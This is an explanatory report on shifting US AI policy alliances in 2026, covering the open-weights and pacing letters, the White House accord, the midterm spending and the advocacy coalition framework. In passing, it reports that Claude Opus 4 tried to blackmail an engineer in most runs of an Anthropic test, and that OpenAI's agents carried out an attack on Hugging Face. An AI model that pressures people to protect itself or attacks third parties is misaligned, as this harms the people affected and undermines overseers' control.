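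The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described the letter as the rest of the industry opposing the closed laboratories, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed it. That description was out of date about a day later. Altman said he was "glad to see" the support for open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft, and Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that had not.

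"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from individuals, followed on 28 July. An employee's signature doesn't commit the employer to anything, but two companies also endorsed the letter.

| | Open-weights letter | "Pacing the Frontier": the company | "Pacing the Frontier": prominent employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Signed late | Endorsed it | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| **Google** | Signed late | No endorsement reported | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety at Google DeepMind |
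| **Meta** | Signed on the first day | No endorsement reported | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |
| **Microsoft** | Signed on the first day; organised the letter | No endorsement reported | None named in news reports |
| **Nvidia** | Signed on the first day | No endorsement reported | None named in news reports |
| **Anthropic** | Did not sign | Endorsed it | Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, co-founders |
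| **SpaceX, which owns xAI** | Signed late; xAI has no separate entry | No endorsement reported | None named in news reports |

OpenAI was the only one of these companies to formally back both letters. Axios reported that Altman had talked to the White House about tools for pacing AI, and that he wanted the government to hold them and make the decisions. OpenAI could easily endorse both letters because neither obliged it to publish or delay a model.

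Meta was the most visibly divided company. On the day its chief scientist signed the pacing letter, Zuckerberg complained to The New York Times that his competitors' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that he also said controlling AI tightly would mean abandoning American values. Zuckerberg and his chief scientist therefore disagreed, and the signatures on the letter don't make Meta a supporter of pacing.

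Musk publicly supported the open-weights letter before SpaceX signed it, writing "Jensen is right" about Huang's post. SpaceX was missing from the first list of signatories but appeared on the later one. Because SpaceX signed as a company, the list doesn't show whether the researchers at xAI agreed.

The pacing letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison compared the two letters. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Wildeford thought they wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies could simply stop. That is a fair challenge to Amodei, who signed as a chief executive, but most signatories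 had no power to make their companies stop.

### Who supported Amodei in September

The agreement became stronger on 12 September, when Amodei asked companies to slow down immediately. Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic was going to. This is a stronger commitment than a signature because outsiders can check whether the evaluators are admitted. Musk wrote "Dario is right", seven weeks after saying that Huang was right. White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that developers were coming together while policymakers around the world were still divided. But neither Altman nor Musk accepted a specific limit on how fast he would improve his models.

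Zuckerberg disagreed on 15 September. He suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over its own safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was willing to delay a particular model but wanted Meta to make that decision.

Sacks's position was closer to Zuckerberg's than his attacks on Amodei suggest. He disagreed with Amodei over rules for everyone else, but he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had good commercial reasons to slow down, because customers disliked unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits. According to Townhall, he also thought a voluntary slowdown would allow a more sensible discussion than the one Sanders was offering.

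Other conservatives claimed the episode had been staged. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) noted that The Wall Street Journal had published its story about Jacob Coxon's resignation 18 minutes before he announced it. It added that the first three accounts to promote his post belonged to people whose groups received money through a fund connected to an investor in Anthropic. These details suggest he had help with publicity, which is common for people who resign in protest and doesn't mean he was insincere.

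The same article notes that 76 percent of sampled accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but most people who use X live outside the United States. It also names Meta's open models as the competitors with the most to lose from regulation and says they trail the best closed models by about four months, but that is Epoch's figure for the best open models from any country.

People who wanted a halt also gained access to politicians that autumn. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one member of Congress and found that at least six wanted to question him. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi says that most of the newly interested lawmakers were Democrats. He also reports that Casar was convinced of the danger by Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

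### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what he called an accord on "super intelligence". Each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

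This document was the first of the year to bring Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia together. A company can do everything it calls for at any speed of development, with open or closed weights, which probably explains how such different companies could sign. The outside auditor resembled the first step of Amodei's plan, but the document left out the limits on progress that were supposed to follow. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. Amodei therefore gained the president's support for outside checks but not for slowing down.

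### The November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Both AI funds claimed success, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives enough detail to compare them. The averages below are calculated from the article's totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **What it wanted** | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
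| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates for Congress it backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Elected** | 41, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported | 10 |
| **Average spending per candidate** | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First won 59 percent. These rates don't show which was more influential, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. An Intercept analysis, reported by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, so neither had tested its arguments much where the result was in doubt.

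Leading the Future did badly in the races where it took risks. Its best-known defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Darline Graham, a Republican senator the network supported, lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. Reports of spending on her behalf range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million, probably because they count different affiliated committees. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Republicans the network backed in competitive districts in North Carolina and Montana also lost. But Republicans were losing all over the country, so AI money may have had little effect on these results.

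Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. Wiener takes over the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. The fund had also sided against the Democratic left in March, when it spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger in a North Carolina primary.

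The largest donors gave far more than these two funds spent on candidates. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to political campaigns and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. In September, the same month OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, Greg Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Musk put more than $445 million into the election, including about $224 million for Republicans in Texas. He funded the party even though he had just endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which the Republican president rejected.

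Several winning Democrats campaigned against data centres. Casar called the result an early tremor of an AI "earthquake" in American politics, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. The second question combined fear of the technology with anger about electricity bills, so the 56 percent figure overstates how many people voted on AI safety. In a poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor earlier in the autumn, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime.

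Democrats disagree about what a federal AI law should contain. In July, before the campaign, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu linked the pacing letter to a bill for an AI "kill switch". Casar wants a ban, which goes well beyond anything in Wiener's SB 1047.

### Jensen Huang leaves Nvidia and returns

Huang, who had promoted the open-weights letter, was out of his job for 11 days in November. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the 12th, after disclosing personal behaviour that the board said was inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. He had admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, although the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about that suspicion. On the 17th he offered to return. The board said that it did not intend to reinstate him, according to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

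Six days later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as CEO, the Associated Press confirmed in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Trump said his intervention had been very important and that the government had assured Nvidia it had no security concerns about Huang's return. He also said Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Musk and other prominent people in Silicon Valley had supported a petition for Huang's reinstatement. Three House committees were still due to question Huang in early December about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally. Federal prosecutors were investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore where the woman had been an executive. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

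The established facts about Huang's resignation and return concern chips and export controls. Neither the Associated Press nor NPR connects either event to open weights or reports any change in Nvidia's policy on them. After his return, Huang became a symbol for some supporters of openness. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion article for the conservative site Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) writes that Anthropic's worst nightmare is open-weight models and champions like the "recently reinstated" Huang. That is Wilcox's interpretation, and the board gave no such reason for bringing Huang back.

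The scandal had a clearer effect on the argument over chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Lawmakers also became more interested in closing other gaps in the export controls. When Amodei backed three bills to do so on 30 November, OpenAI supported them too, The Business Times reports. Four months after defending open weights alongside Nvidia, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in asking for limits on what Nvidia could sell.

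### Criticism of the November essays from both directions

Amodei's proposals of 30 November satisfied neither people who wanted to stop AI development nor the conservatives who had accused him of trying to form a cartel. In the essay he called a pause or halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. His position ruled out the ban Casar wanted, and safety experts still thought his rules too weak, as Common Dreams reports.

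Critics on the right paid more attention to Amodei's motives than to his five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reprinted a parody in which he asks the government to slow his competitors just enough for Anthropic to stay ahead. Shortly before the essay appeared, Wilcox had argued that Anthropic had no business lecturing anyone about responsible AI, citing an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic designed that experiment and published the result itself, so it is better evidence that the models can be dangerous than that the company hides the danger. The result also supports Amodei's case for testing, which Wilcox doesn't consider.

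The proposals did offer something to people who had fought preemption in 2025. Amodei said that a federal law should set minimum safeguards and leave states free to adopt stricter ones, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Leading the Future had campaigned for the opposite during the election. Such a law could appeal to the child-safety groups and Republican populists who had opposed the ten-year ban, even if they had no interest in recursive self-improvement. But the Republicans would have to vote with a Democratic majority against their own president, who was unlikely to welcome the law, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

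The three chip bills in Amodei's programme could pass in 2026, because lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that had to pass before the end of that year. The rest of the programme had to wait for the new Congress in January 2027.

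## Why the alliances keep changing

In 2026 Elon Musk sided with both Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei, and OpenAI sided with Nvidia on open weights but against it on chip exports. Alliances can change without anyone changing their mind, although critics tend to call such moves hypocrisy and may sometimes be right.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
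|---|---|---|
| **Separate questions.** People disagree about releasing weights, the pace of development, who should regulate, and China, and these disagreements don't line up. | Each bill or letter produces a new line-up. | The same people oppose each other whatever the question. |
| **Commercial interest.** Companies want what suits their place in the market. | A company changes its policy soon after it gains or loses a lead. | Companies keep their policy when their position changes, or support rules that cost them money. |
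| **Shocks.** A strong Chinese model or a security incident changes beliefs. | Many people move soon after the same event, including some with nothing to gain. | People cite the event as proof of what they already thought. |
| **A shared opponent.** Allies have little else in common. | They part once they have won, or when they have to write a law of their own. | They agree on a detailed law and keep campaigning for it. |

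Alliances would be unstable if people's answers to each policy question were unrelated to their answers to the others. Four of these questions are whether developers should be free to publish weights, whether development should slow down, whether Washington rather than the states should make the rules, and whether America should sell advanced chips to China. Two people who answered yes or no at random would agree on all four only one time in 16, and disagree on all four just as rarely. In the other 14 cases, they would be allies on some bills and opponents on others. Real alliances should be steadier than this because the answers are related, since someone who fears AI is more likely to want it both closed and slow. But OpenAI could support both the open-weights letter and the chip bills without contradicting itself, because the letter was about weights and the bills were about China.

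*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) presents this kind of overlap as an advantage. When people who disagree on one issue agree on another, they sometimes hear a familiar argument from someone they expected to oppose them, which makes the other side easier to understand.

Fortune (2024) reported that some of the companies opposing SB 1047, the California safety bill, had previously called for regulation. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) draws lessons from the divisions the bill exposed among people who work on AI. A company can sincerely want a federal law while opposing a state one, but the federal law it later supports is a better guide to its motives, and OpenAI's 2026 proposal was weak on enforcement.

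Commercial interest is the favorite explanation among the companies' critics, but it is easily stretched to fit any decision. In the usual version, leaders keep their weights closed and followers publish theirs. This fits the AI Alliance of 2023, but Meta was behind when it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. The reason could be that a company needs secrecy while it catches up, but then being behind could lead to either choice, and the theory no longer explains why a company makes one rather than the other. The explanation works better where a company's interest is obvious in advance. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people build AI, and Huang opposes a slowdown.

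The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest case of allies who shared only an opponent. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) describes a more durable kind of alliance, an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which groups support the same policy for different reasons. It proposed that people worried about present harms and people worried about the distant future could cooperate this way, for example to protect public debate from AI systems. Two years later, the pause letter set many of those people against each other. But the supporters of SB 1047, including Geoffrey Hinton and the actors' union, had different worries and still stayed together until the veto, probably because they had a finished bill to defend.

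### The advocacy coalition framework

Political scientists were studying alliances like these long before anyone argued about model weights. In the 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework, and their early research dealt mainly with American energy and environmental policy. They define an advocacy coalition as a group of people who share basic beliefs about a policy and coordinate their actions to more than a trivial degree. Signing the same letter once would hardly qualify. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, describe three levels of belief:

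- **Deep core beliefs** are general values, such as how far to trust governments or markets.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply those values to one field. They include how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should have authority over it.
- **Secondary beliefs** concern details and means, such as the rules of a particular programme.

*Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007) gives an example from Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. People there disagreed on a core question, whether to develop the land or preserve it, but they might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion was severe.

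Under the framework, people give up secondary beliefs before they admit that a core belief is wrong. When core beliefs are in dispute, allies and opponents should stay much the same for about a decade. A major policy change needs a shock from outside or inside the field, gradual learning or a negotiated agreement, and even these may not be enough.

Alliances in AI policy do not seem to stay stable for a decade, and one possible reason is that the field is young. Sabatier reserves the word "mature" for fields in which people have specialised for a long time and agencies, interest groups and research institutions have their own units for the subject. In AI policy, PauseAI dates from 2023 and Leading the Future from 2025. Coalitions in older fields have not always been stable either. Weible and Nohrstedt report that some studies found steady coalitions and others found members defecting.

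AI companies may instead have changed only their secondary beliefs, but this is too easy a defense of the theory, because anyone can call a belief secondary after a company drops it. Sabatier treats a preference as core if it concerns the whole field, matters a great deal to the people in it and has divided them for some time. Preferences about releasing weights have met those conditions since at least 2023. OpenAI and Meta have both changed what they release since then. Under the framework, that is unexpected unless their earlier policies never expressed a firm belief.

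One of the framework's hypotheses is that leaders of groups with a cause have less freedom to change their position than leaders of groups with a material interest. PauseAI would lose its members if it supported faster development, whereas Meta can close a model and keep its advertisers. The venture firm a16z has held its position as steadily as most campaigners, but its interest in start-ups hasn't changed.

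Research on older disputes doesn't settle how much beliefs matter compared with self-interest. Sabatier cites a study of offshore oil leasing in which self-interest mattered more to commercial groups than to ideological ones. In another study, political actors gave up some core beliefs for votes and party unity. But in a dispute over protected areas off the California coast, shared beliefs were a better predictor of who worked together than perceptions of power were.

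The framework also distinguishes shocks that come from outside a policy field from those that come from inside it. DeepSeek's R1 came from outside American AI policy, and it gave security hawks reasons both to publish American models and to keep them secret. The attack on Hugging Face came from inside, since OpenAI's agents carried it out. Under the framework, an inside shock should make the dominant side doubt itself and encourage its opponents. OpenAI did suspend some training within weeks, and pause campaigners cited the attack as evidence. But supporters of open weights also felt confirmed, because Hugging Face had used an open model to investigate. The framework allows for this, since people interpret new information through beliefs they already hold, so a shock can make them more vocal without changing their minds.

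People in a bitter dispute also tend to think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they really are, which Sabatier calls the "devil shift". Two possible examples are David Sacks's claim that Amodei was behind Hassabis's plan for a standards body and Techdirt's claim, in a headline, that Anthropic wants to ban everything good about open models. Exaggerated fear of an opponent makes almost any ally look acceptable, which helps to explain alliances between groups that have little else in common.

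### What studies of AI policy have found

Few academic studies test any of this on AI, and most of those cover the years before the alliances of 2025 and 2026. The most detailed is *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026). In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 American state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also examined four laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022.

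Both parties supported early AI rules, partly because neither had yet claimed the issue. Politicians and lobbyists could choose which existing debate to attach it to, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, a law on facial recognition won support from both parties when its backers presented it as a matter for schools as well as the police. Businesses sometimes wanted regulation too. In Idaho, bail bond companies had a reason to support rules for software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial, because the software threatened their business.

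Jacobson and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-consensus". Republicans might accept a light rule because it implicitly approves the use of AI, while Democrats accept the same rule as a first step towards a stricter one. The White House accord of September 2026 could be an example, since Anthropic wanted outside checks to lead to limits on progress and Trump did not.

The survey was small, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The case studies include only bills that passed, so they can't show what makes an alliance fail. They also compare political parties, not the open-weight, closed and pause camps. But Jacobson and colleagues found signs that the parties were starting to divide from each other on AI. If that continues, alliances on AI should become steadier, because a person's party would predict their answers to several of the separate questions.

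*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines what businesses and other groups wanted from the EU's AI Act. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, uses the advocacy coalition framework to compare the Act the EU adopted in 2024 with submissions to a 2020 consultation. Those submissions came three years before Mistral and three governments tried to weaken the rules for general-purpose models, so they can't explain why the governments changed position.

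*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) investigates industry's influence on early US lawmaking by sorting testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 into recurring themes. This method can show which stories witnesses told, but not whether they believed them.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated the politics using AI agents, which played companies, governments and other organisations and could propose joint action to one another. The agents made 74 proposals about 15 laws and policies, and seven pairs agreed to work together. One pair was Anthropic and the governor of California on SB 53, which is plausible, since Anthropic endorsed that bill and the governor signed it. Another was Anthropic and OpenAI on SB 1047, where the real companies took different sides.

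In another test, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told the agents to seek partners from the other country, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A simulation like this may help identify partners that nobody had considered, but it is poor evidence of why real companies change sides.

### Elon Musk

Musk feared AI for nearly a decade before he had a commercial interest in a pause. In 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and the next year he helped to found OpenAI. He left its board in 2018. He incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, so by the time he signed the pause letter, dated 22 March, both his beliefs and his commercial interest favoured a pause.

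When he introduced xAI that July, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could. He still described the same danger, but he thought a pause was unrealistic, so he now planned to try to build a good version himself. In March 2024 he published the weights of xAI's first Grok model, about two weeks after suing OpenAI partly for abandoning its promise of openness. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the release, since it would have been awkward to demand openness from OpenAI while keeping Grok closed.

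A less flattering account is that Musk supports whatever would hold back the companies ahead of him. A pause would have stopped OpenAI, and free models limit what closed companies can charge. The best evidence against this is his support for SB 1047, which he described as a tough call. xAI was then building a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, so the bill would probably have covered its next models. But OpenAI opposed the bill, so supporting it still put him against his main rival.

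Musk's endorsements of Huang and Amodei in 2026 are compatible, since someone can want AI to be open and also to develop slowly. He gave up little by making them. He accepted no limit on xAI's progress, and his company ignored the New York City Council's subpoena. We can't tell from the record whether belief or self-interest matters more to him, because almost every step he has taken is consistent with both. The answer would be clearer if he slowed xAI while his competitors continued.

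### Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy appears to have moved much further than Musk, from publishing models to campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2, he worked on a similar model in his dormitory room as a student. He planned to publish it but decided not to, because he wanted developers to get used to being careful before models became dangerous.

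In July 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI sold only as a service. The group published a large training dataset called the Pile and then a series of models. GPT-J, released in June 2021 with 6 billion weights, was the largest open model of its type at the time. GPT-NeoX followed in February 2022 with 20 billion, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Leahy defended these releases on safety grounds, arguing that researchers outside the big companies needed models to study and that the companies already had stronger ones.

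He co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company, in March 2022. The following year he signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and by October he was working with ControlAI to ask governments to halt the development of human-level AI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he would become ControlAI's US director.

Leahy was concerned about dangerous AI before all of this and remained so. He changed his view of how to deal with it, the kind of change the framework predicts will come first. His interests explain little, because he was campaigning for a halt more than two years before he took a full-time job doing so, and while he still ran an AI company. Circumstances had changed, since OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 between GPT-NeoX and the pause letter.

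He may also have changed his mind less than his career suggests. A person can consistently support both publishing a copy of a model that a company already sells and forbidding superintelligence. His jobs and signatures don't show which event persuaded him that governments had to stop development. EleutherAI continued to publish models after he left. Its researchers also took the danger seriously, but they tried to make open models safer, including through their work on *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study that filtered dangerous biology out of training data.

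### Yoshua Bengio, who stayed where he was

Yoshua Bengio has asked for strong limits on advanced AI since March 2023, and his allies have changed repeatedly.

| | On Bengio's side | Opposed or did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter, March 2023** | Musk | Altman, Amodei |
| **Extinction statement, May 2023** | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Musk |
| **SB 1047, August 2024** | Musk; Amodei's Anthropic, with reservations | Altman's OpenAI, Meta |
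| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

Musk, Altman and Amodei each appear in both columns of the table, but most of this can be explained without any of them changing their minds. Altman could believe that AI might kill everyone and still oppose a six-month pause and a state law. The best explanation for the line-ups is therefore that people are answering separate questions.

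They don't explain why Altman and Amodei, who both declined to sign the pause letter in 2023, wanted a slower pace in 2026, when the question was much the same. Amodei says he changed his mind because circumstances had changed. By then Anthropic had also become a leading company, which gave it more influence over any rules and more to lose from a delay. Amodei's long-standing fear and the cost of Anthropic's six-week delay make his account credible, but they don't rule out a commercial motive. Altman's motives are harder to judge, because OpenAI had just caused an incident that led to widespread alarm, and it needed to reassure customers and lawmakers.

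Bengio had also changed his mind shortly before the table begins. After ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and 20 years. He was a university professor with no frontier company to protect, so this is the clearest case of an event changing someone's belief. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, was not persuaded by the same product.
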